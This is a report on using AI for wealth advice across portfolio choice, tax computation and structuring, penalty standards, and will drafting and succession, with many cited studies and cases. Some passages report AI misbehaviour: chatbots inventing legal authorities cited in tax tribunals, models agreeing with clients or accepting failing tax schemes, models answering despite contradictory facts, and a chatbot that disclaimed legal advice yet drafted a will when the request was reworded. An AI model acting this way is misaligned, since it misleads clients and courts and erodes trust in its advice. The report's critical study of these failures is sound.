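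Models typically err by relying too much on one answer from the client, while human advisers rely too much on their own preferences. A firm can easily detect the model's error by changing one fact and running the client's case again. It cannot test a human adviser this way if the adviser remembers the first meeting. The firm also cannot leave the checking to clients, since participants in the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues barely distinguished good advice from bad.

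### Conflicts to refer to a person

Software can do most of the assessment. It can collect the facts, identify missing information, work out the client's investment horizon, liquidity needs and capacity for loss, and rule out products the client cannot afford to hold. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, should do the calculations. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) studied the harder task of picking stocks and found that language models made recurring errors, such as carrying mistakes from one step to the next and relying on outdated information.

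A firm could use three limits to choose a portfolio. Let *W* be the largest stock holding that fits the client's risk tolerance, *C* the largest that fits her capacity for loss, and *N* the smallest that is likely to reach her goals. If *N* exceeds neither *W* nor *C*, at least one portfolio meets every requirement, and the software can recommend a stock holding between *N* and the lower of *W* and *C*. This also corrects the main fault in the evidence, because an "aggressive" answer cannot push the recommendation above *C*.

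If *N* is greater than *W* or *C*, no portfolio is suitable, and the case should go to a person. For the engineer, *W* is 80%, *C* is 40% and *N* is 56%. Once he agrees to delay buying the flat by a year, *N* drops to 35% and the software can complete the advice. Another client might refuse all risk even though her savings will run out at 85 unless they grow. Two of the models that Bakshi and colleagues tested would have followed her answer. An adviser can explain what the refusal will probably cost and ask whether she would prefer to spend less.

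Couples who disagree need the same treatment. The American survey behind that research asks about the risk that "you and your partner" are willing to take, so a single answer may hide a disagreement. A changed answer is simpler to handle, as software can ask the client about it first and involve an adviser only if the reply is unclear.

The case for human judgement here is weaker than it looks, because none of these studies compares people with software at helping a client choose between conflicting goals. The Canadian evidence also suggests that an adviser who resolves the conflict alone may follow his own preferences. The adviser should instead explain the options and their trade-offs to the client, and record her choice and her reasons.

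The limits depend on judgement. The engineer's *C* is 40% because the calculation assumes that stocks might halve. If the firm assumed a fall of 40%, *C* would be 50%, and some cases that now go to an adviser would not. People at the firm have to choose that assumption, and their choice applies to every client. An adviser should also see the cases in which a modest change in the assumption would reverse the result.

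## Tax structuring

Some tax questions are the easiest part of wealth advice to automate because, unlike the choice of portfolio, they have a definite answer. The tax on a client's pension, for example, can be calculated to the dollar. Automation is harder when a client wants to pay less tax, because the answer may then depend on why she acted and whether a court would agree with her.

Tax structuring involves three tasks, and an AI system can do one well and another badly. Suppose an American business owner is about to sell her company at a gain of $20 million. The first task is computation on given facts, such as working out that she will owe about $4 million at the 20% federal rate. The second is finding a structure, such as an arrangement that could produce a $20 million loss on paper and so cancel the gain. The third is taking a position by claiming that loss on her return, which the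 IRS may dispute for years.

### Computing tax on given facts

Language models were poor at computing tax returns in 2025. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on 51 invented federal returns, supplying every fact they needed and accepting a return only if every checked line matched exactly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of returns right. It got 81% of individual lines right, but an error on one line often causes errors on the lines that depend on it.

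Some errors were tiny, as when Claude Opus 4 used the tax brackets to calculate a tax of $2,789 on $26,000 of taxable income. The IRS instructions require people with less than $100,000 of taxable income to use a printed table, which gives $2,792. A conventional tax program avoids this mistake because its developers have coded the table, and it gives the same answer every time. The researchers work for Column Tax, which makes such a program.

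The newest models do only slightly better unaided. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, used the benchmark for the 2025 tax year. OpenAI's GPT-6 got 38% of returns right unaided and 66% with web search, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 40% and 64%.

GPT-6 did far better when it wrote a program instead of doing the sums itself. Han and colleagues split each form into cells, the boxes that hold a number or a yes-or-no answer, and the model wrote a short function for each cell from the official instructions. The researchers ran the functions on example returns that people had prepared, and the model rewrote any function that gave a wrong answer. They then froze GPT-6's program and tested it on returns they had kept back, and it got all of them right.

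The repair method accounts for only part of the result. GPT-6 reached 95% when it wrote the program in a single pass, and ordinary debugging also took it to 100%. With Opus 5.5, ordinary debugging reached 95% and the repair method only 85%. The percentages also fit samples of 50 returns for the unaided models and 40 for the programs, not the reported 51, so the two sets of scores may not cover the same returns. A bigger limitation is that the returns tested only about 73% of the branches, the alternative routes through the calculation that apply to different taxpayers. A client with unusual affairs could easily need an untested branch.

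Even so, this is good evidence for handing settled tax rules to tested software. Neither benchmark includes people for comparison, but for *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2014), the US Government Accountability Office sent staff posing as taxpayers to 19 branches of tax-preparation chains, and only two calculated the right refund. Those preparers did not advise wealthy families, and 19 visits are too few to show much about the whole trade, but the result gives little support to a rule that a person should do the arithmetic.

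Han and colleagues also compared 50 randomly chosen cells of Opus 5.5's code with a human-written version. The two were equivalent in 43 cells. The model was wrong in six of the other seven, and the human version was wrong in one, where it gave widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions. The human code was more accurate, but the comparison exposed errors in both. Because code applies the same rule to every client, a corrected line stays right for all of them until the law changes, while an unnoticed error is repeated just as consistently.

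All this assumes the facts are right. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six models short US tax cases containing planted contradictions. In one case, Alice earned $39,212 and filed separately from her husband, so she owed $6,621 in tax. When the researchers added a sentence stating that the couple filed jointly, GPT-5 mini still answered $6,621. The four most accurate models gave the original answer without warning in 63–76% of contradictory cases, although they could have declined to answer. When asked only to check the facts, the same models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions.

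A firm should therefore run a separate consistency check before it calculates anything. In this experiment, the check lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most about five percentage points. The check cannot determine which of two conflicting statements is true. If the business owner's form gives Florida as her home but her diary shows her in New York for most of the year, someone has to ask her which is correct.

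Models' scores on American tax tests are also a weak guide to how well they handle tax work in other countries. In *TaxPraBen* (2026), a test of Chinese tax practice, every model struggled with reasoning tasks, and Chinese models handled local terms and policies better than foreign ones. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), which used German university examinations, specialist training mattered more than a model's size.

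### Finding structures

Rich clients already use chatbots to look for tax structures. Arista told Burroughes that clients ask AI to model the tax on a move, a business sale, a gift or a death. They also bring jurisdiction comparison tables that a lawyer would not produce in a single sitting.

Spear's asked three wealth advisers to judge chatbots' plans for a 35-year-old founder expecting £100 million from a sale. Francesco Grosoli of CMB Monaco was impressed that the answers covered trusts, family investment companies and life insurance within seconds. Nathan Valbonesi of Weatherbys Bank noticed that they left out offshore bonds and loan trusts, among other things. John Jopp of LGT Wealth Management found that the growth projections ignored the client's withdrawals, an omission that made a large difference over 30 years. The three advisers compete with the chatbots for clients and judged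 only one case.

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) set a harder test. They reconstructed 36 known American tax schemes, each of which took at least nine hours of expert work. They gave two models the taxpayer's starting position, the goals and the relevant law, and asked for a scheme. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working one in 11 cases and Claude 3.5 in seven. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

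One of o1-preview's schemes appeared to be new, as the researchers searched for an earlier description of it and found none. It uses a straddle, a pair of financial bets in which one side gains whatever the other loses, held in a common trust fund that several investors share. Suppose the business owner holds 90% of the fund when it sells the losing side at a $20 million loss, so her share of the loss is $18 million. The other investors then put in enough money to reduce her share of the fund to 10%. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning side at a $20 million gain, and her share of the gain is $2 million. She now has a net loss of $16 million to set against other income.

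Models were worse at recognising schemes that fail. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 schemes to make it fail, then asked newer models whether the result was still "viable", meaning reasonably arguable. An expert would have rejected all 36, but OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. None of the three called a failing scheme correct, but only because the researchers had reworded the failing versions until that stopped happening. When models graded schemes that other models had written, their grades correlated with the expert's at only 0.30 to 0.48.

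These results support using AI to search for ideas and an expert to reject the bad ones. A useless suggestion, such as a charitable remainder trust for people who give little to charity, wastes only the time spent reading it if nobody acts on it. A client who wants to hear that a scheme works should be especially wary of a model that tends to agree.

### Invented authorities

A taxpayer who takes a disputed position needs legal authority for it, and language models sometimes invent that authority. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), Felicity Harber appealed to the UK's First-tier Tribunal against a £3,265 penalty for not notifying HMRC, the tax authority, of a capital gains tax liability. She cited nine earlier rulings. According to the Law Gazette, AI had invented all nine, though the judge accepted that she did not know this and had received them from "a friend in a solicitor's office". She lost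 the appeal (UHY, accountants). The tribunal acknowledged that invented cases matter less where the law is well settled (quoted in Lewis Silkin, 2024), but added that they waste time and public money.

Many similar cases have followed. *AI at the tax tribunal* (Cattell, 2026) discusses three from the First-tier Tribunal alone. In the Upper Tribunal, Marc Gunnarsson cited three fictitious decisions in a dispute over £12,918 of pandemic support, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer’s failed appeal against HMRC*. Omar Rafique, a former restaurateur, faced a demand for about £51,200. Ross Martin reports that Rafique repeatedly sent the tribunal fabricated authorities and ignored its directions, and that the judge refused to revive his appeal. He avoided a finding of contempt, according to City AM's *Tax judge criticises ‘fabricated AI cases’ cited in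 appeal against HMRC*.

Professionals have made the same mistake. In *Thomas v. CIR* (2024), a U.S. Tax Court judge found that a lawyer's memorandum relied on cases that did not exist as cited. The court addressed the problem again in February 2026 in *Clinco v. Commissioner*, which Federal Tax Procedure (2026) identifies as the court's first treatment of it in an opinion rather than an order. The dispute concerned more than $2.2 million of unreported restaurant receipts, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The judge was not certain that the taxpayer's lawyer had used AI and decided that "a bit of embarrassment" was enough for now, Parker Tax Publishing reports. Even the IRS has filed a motion with nonexistent AI-generated citations, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Katherine Jordan Quoted on AI Misuse in U.S. Tax Court*.

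*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 British entries by late October 2026, drawn from all areas of law and including suspected and disputed ones. About 64% involved people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves, and 18% involved lawyers acting for others. One of the newest entries is a tax case, *LMT Property Investors v Revenue Scotland*. In Canada, researchers counted 132 cases over two years, 108 of them involving people without lawyers, according to the Western Standard's *Tax Court judge slams AI-generated fake case law in CRA dispute*. The researchers regard this as a minimum because they could count only fabrications that a judge noticed and mentioned. We can't tell from these counts how often AI invents a case, because nobody knows how many filings used it.

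A program can check whether a case exists by looking it up in a legal database, so invented cases are not a strong argument for human judgement. In *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal judge refused HMRC's request to strike out an appeal with a subtler fault. Elden cited real cases, but UHY describes the extracts he attributed to them as inaccurate, irrelevant or unsupported. To catch that kind of error, someone, or another program, has to read the judgment and compare it with the claim.

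### Rules that depend on purpose

Some tax rules depend on why the taxpayer took certain steps, as well as on who transferred what and when. Legislators cannot foresee every arrangement, so without these rules anyone could escape a tax by arranging the right steps.

Section 7701(o) of the US Internal Revenue Code sets out the economic substance test. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it, in both cases apart from federal income tax effects. For individuals, the section covers only business and income-producing activities, so it does not apply to an ordinary gift to a child. It could well apply to o1-preview's scheme, which the expert graded on the legal materials in the prompt. The two sides of a straddle cancel out, so the business owner would probably have to explain why she wanted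 one.

The step transaction doctrine lets an American court treat several formally separate steps as one. Under one version of the test, the court combines steps that the parties intended from the start to produce a single result. The paperwork in *Smaldino v. Commissioner* (2021) showed a husband giving his wife part of a family property company, and the wife giving it a day later to a trust for his children and grandchildren. This route would have used her gift tax exemption as well as his. The Tax Court taxed the whole gift as his, partly because she testified that she had promised beforehand to pass it on and could not have changed her mind.

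The UK's general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, depends less on what the client privately thought. It applies to an abusive arrangement if it is reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the arrangement's main purposes. An arrangement is abusive only if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test, because a judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must still ask whether a reasonable person could disagree. Contrived steps count against the taxpayer, as does a result that conflicts with the policy behind the tax rules. HMRC must obtain an independent panel's opinion before it uses the rule.

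AI can easily write a memorandum stating that the business owner entered the straddle to diversify her investments. If she never had that aim, the memorandum is false, and a lawyer who questions her will probably find out. Under American penalty regulations, advice does not protect a taxpayer if it assumes a purpose that she knows, or has reason to know, is unlikely to be hers. Supplying a purpose after the fact is objectionable whether AI or a human adviser does it.

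Software can help to record a genuine purpose. It can ask the client what she wants from the sale before it mentions any structure, and save her answer with the date. If she first hears about diversification from the system that is recommending the straddle, her later agreement is poor evidence that diversification was her purpose. Courts also infer purpose from conduct, and software may be good at predicting what they will infer from bank records and emails. But the purpose has to come from the client, and the adviser has to test whether she means it.

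### How confident an adviser must be

US tax rules allow taxpayers to take positions that may turn out to be wrong, but only if the legal support is strong enough. Of the percentages below, only the figure for "more likely than not" comes from the regulations, and those for the first two standards are practitioners' rough conventions.

| Standard | Rough chance of success | Where it usually applies |
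|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | 20% | A position that the return discloses |
| Substantial authority | 40% | A position that the return does not disclose |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | An adviser's position on a tax shelter |

Whether a tax position has substantial authority depends on the weight of the statutes, regulations, court decisions and official rulings for and against it. A professional's opinion does not count as authority, and presumably neither does a chatbot's answer. An invented case adds no weight, so a position that relies on one may have much less than the 40% chance of being upheld that it appears to have.

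Suppose the owner's $4 million saving has a 20% chance of surviving a challenge. If she loses, she pays the $4 million she would have owed anyway, plus a 20% penalty of $0.8 million. Assuming that the IRS always audits her, and ignoring interest and fees, the expected value of claiming the loss is

0.2 × $4m − 0.8 × $0.8m = +$0.16m

A system that maximises expected savings would therefore make the claim. An adviser generally could not support it on an undisclosed return, because a 20% chance of success is well below the substantial authority standard. If the arrangement counts as a tax shelter, even disclosure would not normally be enough. Fees of more than $160,000 would also eliminate the expected savings.

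More generally, if *p* is the chance of success and *k* is the penalty rate, a claim has a positive expected value whenever

p > k ÷ (1 + k)

With a 20% penalty, the break-even chance is about 17%. If the court finds that the transaction lacked economic substance and the owner did not disclose it, the penalty is 40% and the break-even chance rises to about 29%. Her claim would then lose $0.48 million on average. The UK's 60% penalty under the anti-abuse rule would raise the break-even chance to 37.5%. Penalties alone therefore do not reproduce the professional standards, and a system that considers only money will accept some positions that an adviser must refuse.

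The gap becomes enormous if the system also considers the chance of escaping attention. With a 10% chance of audit, the same claim is worth

0.9 × $4m + 0.1 × $0.16m = about $3.62m

Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for lawyers, accountants and others who practise before the IRS, bars them from considering, in written tax advice, the chance that the IRS will not audit the return or raise the issue. It also requires them to use reasonable factual assumptions. The circular does not bind a chatbot and would not ordinarily bind the company that sells it, so a client who asks a chatbot directly loses this protection against reckless advice. Under the penalty rules that apply to the client, the chance of avoiding an audit is still irrelevant to whether a tax position has substantial authority.

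A developer can remove the audit rate from the calculation and make the system reject any position with less than a 40% chance of success. This constraint is sensible, but it works only if the estimate is sound, and models that accept 12 to 20 wrecked schemes out of 36 are unlikely to estimate well. Human estimates have their own bias. Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe how advisers promoting a scheme rework the analysis with a colleague until it has a reasonable basis. A named adviser should still make the final estimate, because she risks a penalty under professional rules if she inflates it.

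### Relying on an AI's advice

A taxpayer can often avoid a US accuracy-related penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith, commonly through reliance on an adviser. Under *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (Tax Court, 2000), she must prove that the adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify the reliance, that she gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information, and that she actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgement. The doctors' defence in that case failed after they relied on insurance sellers for advice about how the policies would be taxed.

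A consumer chatbot would probably fail the first requirement. It has no licence, no professional body oversees it, and the regulations define advice as the analysis or conclusion of "a person, other than the taxpayer". A taxpayer could argue that the company behind the chatbot is a legal person and that the chatbot's answer is the company's conclusion, but most such companies disclaim giving tax advice.

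Courts have also been unsympathetic to people who blame tax software. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court held that using software did not excuse a taxpayer from a penalty, since a program's results depend on what its user enters. In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), the court did excuse a man who had made an isolated data-entry mistake while using a program carefully. That decision is not a precedent, and a slip in reporting income is very different from relying on a chatbot's opinion that a $20 million loss is genuine.

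The information requirement is hard to meet with a short typed question. Most people leave out a great deal when they describe their finances to an AI, and the models in Sadowski and Chudziak's experiment often ignored contradictions in the information they received. A long interview with a well-designed system could do better than a hurried meeting with an accountant.

A saved AI conversation makes reliance easier to prove, because it shows exactly what the owner asked and what she read before filing. The same record could ruin her defence if it showed that she asked about the scheme six times and acted on the only favourable answer, which would be hard to call good faith.

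The defence makes human sign-off valuable even when it catches no errors. If reliance on an adviser removed the $0.8 million penalty, the expected value of the owner's claim would rise from $0.16 million to $0.8 million. However, an adviser who puts the chance of success at one in five cannot honestly write an opinion that the claim will probably succeed, and the defence is unavailable if the transaction lacked economic substance.

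Most likely, AI will draft the advice and an adviser will review and sign it. The three requirements allow her to use software, as they allow her to use a junior colleague, provided the judgement is hers. If she forwards the draft unread, an owner who doesn't know this may still have relied in good faith on a competent professional, but an owner who knows that she merely passes on the system's output is in a much weaker position.

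## Succession of family wealth

Unlike a taxpayer whose return the IRS disputes, the maker of a will cannot explain what they meant, because a will can be proved only after its maker has died, possibly decades after signing it. The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) treats this as one of the features that set wills apart from other documents. The Commission recommends law reforms for England and Wales, and its report is the first comprehensive review of wills legislation in almost 200 years.

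Suppose a 74-year-old founder owns a trading company worth £6 million, a £1 million house and £2 million of investments. He has a daughter who runs the company and two sons who work elsewhere, all from his first marriage. He remarried four years ago, and his second wife is 58.

### What the founder wants

Software can list a founder's assets, draw the family tree and ask when he last made a will. The date matters because marriage in England automatically revokes an earlier will, unless he made it expecting that marriage. Most people don't know this, according to the Law Commission's consultees. Unless that exception applies, a founder whose only will predates his second marriage has no valid will.

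The intestacy rules would then apply. A surviving wife receives £322,000 and half of what remains, and the children share the other half (Law Commission, *Wills Law Reform*, 2025). Here, the wife would get about £4.66 million before tax and each child about £1.45 million. Only £3 million of the estate lies outside the company, so the family would have to sell shares or give her some. If the wife took shares, the daughter would own less than a quarter of the company she runs. A chatbot can work this out in seconds if it is given the wedding date.

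His past promises are harder to establish. If he told his daughter for years that the company would be hers, and she accepted low pay because of it, she may have a claim in proprietary estoppel, a rule under which courts enforce some promises about property. Alsop and Kahrman, in *Ellis v Ellis*, list proprietary estoppel among the usual issues in will disputes.

Software could also mistake a deliberate choice for an error. The Law Gazette reports that in wills containing trusts, 72% of exclusions are linked to estrangement. If the founder leaves out a son, the program should request the reason and record it.

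### Capacity, pressure and the adviser as a witness

The founder needs the mental capacity to make a will. When someone challenges a will after a death, English courts still apply the test from *Banks v Goodfellow* (1870). He must be able to understand that he is making a will, what it will do, how much he owns, and whose claims he should consider. No mental disorder may influence his choices. John Banks believed that evil spirits and a dead man were pursuing him, but the court upheld his will because these delusions had not affected it. A diagnosis or a poor score on a memory test therefore does not by itself prove that the founder lacks capacity.

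The Law Commission would replace this with the test in the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Under that test, a person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision. The Commission expects different results only in marginal cases. For example, someone who cannot understand a will's collateral consequences might fail the newer test. In the founder's case, one such consequence might be that his sons could dismiss his daughter.

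Under the "golden rule", which Templeman J laid down in the 1970s, a solicitor acting for an elderly or seriously ill client should have a doctor assess the client's capacity and witness or approve the will. This is a rule of good practice, so a will can be valid without a doctor's involvement, and a court may still reject one that a doctor approved. The Law Commission considers the rule useful but limited, and recommends a detailed code of practice that anyone preparing wills professionally or for payment would have to take into account. The code would presumably apply to a company selling AI-drafted wills, though perhaps not to a free chatbot.

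Even a client with full capacity may act under pressure. Undue influence over a will means coercion that makes a person act against their own judgement. Whoever challenges the will has to prove it, often with only circumstantial evidence. The Law Commission wants courts to be able to infer undue influence where there are reasonable grounds to suspect it. The person defending the will would then have to show that the wishes in it were freely formed. The suspects are often close relatives. Legal Futures' *AI and online ‘finfluencers’ making job harder, say private client lawyers* reports a 2026 survey of over 500 members of STEP, the professional body for trust and estate practitioners. Two-thirds named adult children as the most frequent financial abusers of older and vulnerable people.

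If a founder's daughter books the appointment and answers the questions for him, a good adviser asks her to wait outside. What the adviser then sees and hears may become evidence after the founder's death. In *Hawes v Burgess* (2013), a daughter arranged and attended her mother's meeting with a solicitor, and the resulting will cut out the mother's son. The Court of Appeal said that a court should find a lack of capacity only on the clearest evidence when an experienced lawyer has met the client and believes she understands. It still refused to uphold the will, because the evidence did not show that the mother had known and approved its contents.

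Madan, of the Canadian trust company Scotiatrust, says that a solicitor leaves behind notes, emails, drafts and billing records, while an AI-drafted will may leave only "a single vague prompt typed into a chatbot at midnight". This is a fair warning about careless users, but a long AI interview could leave a fuller record than many solicitors do, including the time of every question and answer. Relatives may also be able to use that record if legal privilege does not protect it. Cozen O'Connor's *A Caution About Using AI Tools During Estate Planning* (2026) cites a February 2026 ruling in which a federal judge refused that protection to a criminal defendant who had used a public AI tool.

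A chat log's main weakness is that it cannot show who was typing or who was standing beside the founder. Video helps, but it misses anyone behind the camera. An adviser who has met the founder alone can describe the meeting and answer questions about it in court. The best evidence would probably be that adviser's testimony together with a recording.

The founder should also be careful about using AI to rewrite his reasons. Clients already use it to draft letters of wishes, according to Burroughes. Mishcon de Reya's *Godwin v Godwin* (2026) describes a dispute between two brothers over their father's burial. The court gave less weight to AI-assisted witness statements because it could not be satisfied that the words were the witnesses' own. CMS reports that both witnesses said they had written a first draft themselves and then uploaded it to ChatGPT. If the founder has AI polish a letter explaining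 why his daughter should control the company, he should keep the version he wrote.

### Who owns the company and who controls it

Suppose he decides that his wife should have the house and the investments, and the children should benefit from the company. He could arrange this in at least three ways.

| Plan | What each child receives | Who controls the company |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | A third of the shares, worth £2 million on paper | Any two children who vote together |
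| Equal value, unequal control | A third of the dividends and of any sale price | The daughter, who has the only voting shares |
| Discretionary trust | Whatever the trustees decide | The trustees |

Software can show what follows from each plan. With equal shares, the sons would have two-thirds of the votes, enough to remove their sister as a director. They could not change the company's constitution without her, because that takes 75% of the votes.

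It can also calculate the tax. Since April 2026, inheritance tax relief has covered the first £2.5 million of a qualifying business in full and half of anything above that. The taxable part of the company is therefore £1.75 million. With one unused allowance of £325,000, and if the tax comes out of the children's share, the bill is

0.4 × (£1.75m − £0.325m) = £570,000

Everything the wife receives is normally exempt from tax. But one clause in the will can make her share bear the tax on the children's share, and the founder should know that he is choosing whether she or the children bear it.

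The second plan gives the daughter the control she needs to run the company, but the children's shares may not be worth the same. A buyer might pay 30% less for a minority holding without votes, which would reduce each son's £2 million to £1.4 million. The founder could make up the difference with £600,000 in cash for each son. That would take £1.2 million from his wife and increase the tax, because gifts to the sons are not exempt.

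Equality would also depend on the daughter's later decisions. Suppose the company earns £600,000 a year. If it pays out half, each child receives £100,000. If she reinvests everything, her brothers receive nothing that year, while she still draws a salary. Reinvestment may help the business, but it may also be a way to force her brothers out by denying them income. The founder could require a minimum dividend, and a model could estimate how often that would leave the company short of cash.

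The father has to judge how much his daughter deserves, because no model can determine that. If the company was worth £2 million when she took over, it has grown by £4 million under her management. She may regard that growth as hers, and her brothers may reply that her salary already compensated her for it. He also has to weigh his wife's security against the equality his sons expect and any promise he made to his daughter, and more precise figures will not resolve the conflict between these loyalties.

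A trust lets him postpone the division until the trustees have seen how the company performs and whether the children can work together. This may appeal to a founder who doubts his heirs. STEP's survey, reported in Financial Planning Today's *77% of advisers have seen evidence of great wealth transfer*, found that one obstacle was the older generation's lack of confidence in younger people's ability to run the family business. But he must choose the trustees carefully. As trustees, his daughter would be deciding on her own position and his wife could come into conflict with her stepchildren. A professional trustee would charge fees and might know nothing about the trade.

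### Who the client is

If an adviser has agreed to advise a founder on his will, the founder is the client, even if his daughter arranges the meetings and his company pays the bill. In *White v Jones* (1995), the House of Lords held that a solicitor who negligently delays a will can be liable to the people who should have inherited. That duty protects their interest in having the client's wishes carried out, but it does not require the solicitor to argue for a larger share for them.

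Conflicts of interest arise when the adviser already works for several members of the family. An adviser who manages the wife's savings and also advises the founder to put £1.2 million less in his wife's hands is acting against the interests of the wife, who is also a client. The wife needs her own adviser. English solicitors generally may not act for two clients whose interests conflict, regardless of the software they use.

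According to IFA Magazine, 68% of practitioners said the most common conflict in disputes is between children or stepchildren and a surviving parent or stepparent, and more practitioners now offer mediation. Mediation could help this family, but a mediator must be neutral, and the founder's adviser owes him loyalty. She should not also act as mediator without telling everyone that her role has changed.

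A shared AI assistant makes it easier to lose track of whose interests it serves. If the daughter logs in and asks for a plan that "keeps the business stable", the system may recommend the second plan without anyone asking the founder. The firm needs to record who the client is, restrict who may give instructions, and keep what the founder says in confidence out of answers to his relatives. After his death, the instructions will come from his executors, and his daughter should not get access to his old conversations just because she knows the password.

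### Drafting the documents

A language model can produce a fluent will in minutes, but it may contain a fatal mistake. Buckles Law's *AI-Written Wills And The Inheritance Disputes They Can Leave Behind* (2026) gives the example of a will that leaves the family home to one child although the owners hold it as joint tenants. The home then passes to the surviving owner regardless of the will. Other common faults are poorly planned survivorship clauses, which apply when people die soon after one another, and terms borrowed from foreign law.

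The founder's second plan could fail in a similar way. If an AI draft leaves "my non-voting shares" to his sons and the company has never issued any, the gift may have no effect. To make it work, someone also has to change the company's constitution and convert the shares. Pullman & Comley's *AI Do It Yourself Estate Planning Risks* describes the equivalent failure with trusts, where the deed is sound but nobody transfers the assets into the trust.

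An average quality score can hide faults like these. A will that scored 10 out of 10 on eight dimensions and 0 on validity would average 8.9 despite having no legal effect. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) proposes a test that rates AI-drafted contract clauses on nine dimensions and does not let good scores offset a legally decisive defect. The same approach makes sense for wills.

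The available tests of AI on estate planning are small and mostly come from people with something to sell. InvestmentNews' *AI chatbots were tasked with estate planning queries; here's how they scored* (2025) describes a test in which the planning firm EncorEstate Plans put 46 common client questions to four chatbots. Claude earned an A or B for 69% of its answers and Perplexity for 63%, while ChatGPT got a D or F for nearly half. Google's AI Mode stopped after question 19. These models are now more than a year old, and the article gives no scores for human planners.

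The lawyers Alex Sorgo and Jonathan Conder tested AI drafting using the family in Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. Stephenson Harwood's *Sense and sense-AI-bility* reports that the AI misinterpreted instructions, made legal errors and inserted placeholder details, but also sped up drafting and spotted missing information. These findings are consistent with a lawyer using AI for the draft and checking it closely.

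In STEP's survey, 15% of practitioners had come across mistakes in AI-drafted wills, and a further 7% had seen AI-drafted wills that were completely invalid. In the past year, 47% had seen errors by unqualified or incompetent human will writers. These figures are percentages of practitioners, not wills, so they do not show which method fails more often. Most people who have used AI to write a will are presumably still alive, so many of their mistakes have yet to be discovered.

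### Who may draft for someone else

Anyone in England may write wills for money, because the Legal Services Act 2007 does not reserve will-writing for authorised people. It does reserve preparing most property deeds for payment, and preparing the papers for a grant of probate, which confirms an executor's authority. An unauthorised company could therefore sell the founder an AI-drafted will, but probably not a deed that puts his shares into trust during his lifetime.

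American states prohibit the unauthorised practice of law, though their definitions differ. People may write their own wills, and publishers may generally sell blank forms. The law is less clear about products that choose and adapt the wording for a customer. In 1999, a federal court in Texas held that the program Quicken Family Lawyer broke the state's rules. The legislature then exempted software that carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. In Missouri, the judge in *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011) distinguished blank forms from a service that prepares a document from the customer's answers, and let the claim about the service continue. The parties later settled.

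A chatbot that recommends a trust and then writes it does more than either of those products. A disclaimer may not change much in practice. National Law Review's *ChatGPT, Esq. Has Entered the Legal Chatroom* noted that an early version of ChatGPT told users it was not authorised to give legal advice, but still drafted a will if they framed the request correctly.

A wealth adviser who is not a lawyer should be especially careful in the United States, because she is preparing the document for someone else. The usual solution is for a lawyer to review the draft and take responsibility for it. Many advisers seem to want this anyway. In a survey by the financial firm Blackfinch, which its founder describes in International Adviser's *Technology and the evolving role of the adviser*, 78% said they wanted a digital legal platform to include oversight by regulated lawyers.

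### Signing

The founder must sign a written will, or acknowledge his signature, in front of two witnesses who are present at the same time, and both must then sign. A gift to a witness or a witness's spouse fails, though the rest of the will stands, so his daughter's husband would be a poor choice of witness. These rules create evidence, make the founder stop and think, and give him some protection from other people. The Law Commission found no data on how many wills fail because of them, but its consultees often said that homemade wills fail more often than professional ones.

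In England, a will signed electronically or witnessed by video is not currently valid. Temporary rules allowed video witnessing during the pandemic, but they expired in January 2024, according to the Society of Will Writers. An AI agent can arrange the signing, warn against unsuitable witnesses and check a scan of the signed pages, but it cannot serve as a witness.

The formalities for making a will also vary from place to place. Mondaq's *The Risks Of Using Artificial Intelligence To Draft Wills And Testamentary Devices* explains that in New York a person must sign the will at the end and tell each witness that it is their will. New Jersey lets a court accept a defective document if there is clear and convincing evidence that the person meant it to be their will.

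The Law Commission recommends a similar power for English courts, which could then give effect to electronic documents and recordings that show a dead person's settled wishes. AI conversations might qualify, but they could easily mislead a court. If the founder asked a chatbot for six versions of his will in one evening, he may have stopped at the last one because he was tired, not because he had decided on it.

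It would also allow electronic wills, provided that a reliable system links each signature to the person who made it, distinguishes the original from copies and prevents unauthorised changes. Witnesses could attend by video, but they would still be people, so the plan does not include fully automated signing.

None of this is law yet. Under its protocol with the Law Commission, the government should have responded in full within a year, by May 2026. Hansard's *Modernising Wills* (2026) records the minister, Sarah Sackman, telling Parliament on 30 June that the government was still considering the report and would respond "in due course". A Law Society speaker quoted by Today's Wills and Probate did not expect an announcement or draft bill soon.

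### After the founder's death

Software is well suited to much of an executor's work, such as finding accounts, completing tax forms, writing to banks and tracking deadlines. Some of those deadlines protect people who might claim against the estate. If the will leaves the founder's widow too little, she normally has six months from the grant of probate to ask a court for reasonable financial provision. If an AI agent paid the children as soon as the money arrived and her claim then succeeded, the executor could be personally liable.

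The executor also has to vote the founder's shares until they pass to the heirs. If the daughter is the executor, she could vote on her own position as a director. An independent executor can avoid that conflict and decide whether to settle or fight the widow's claim.

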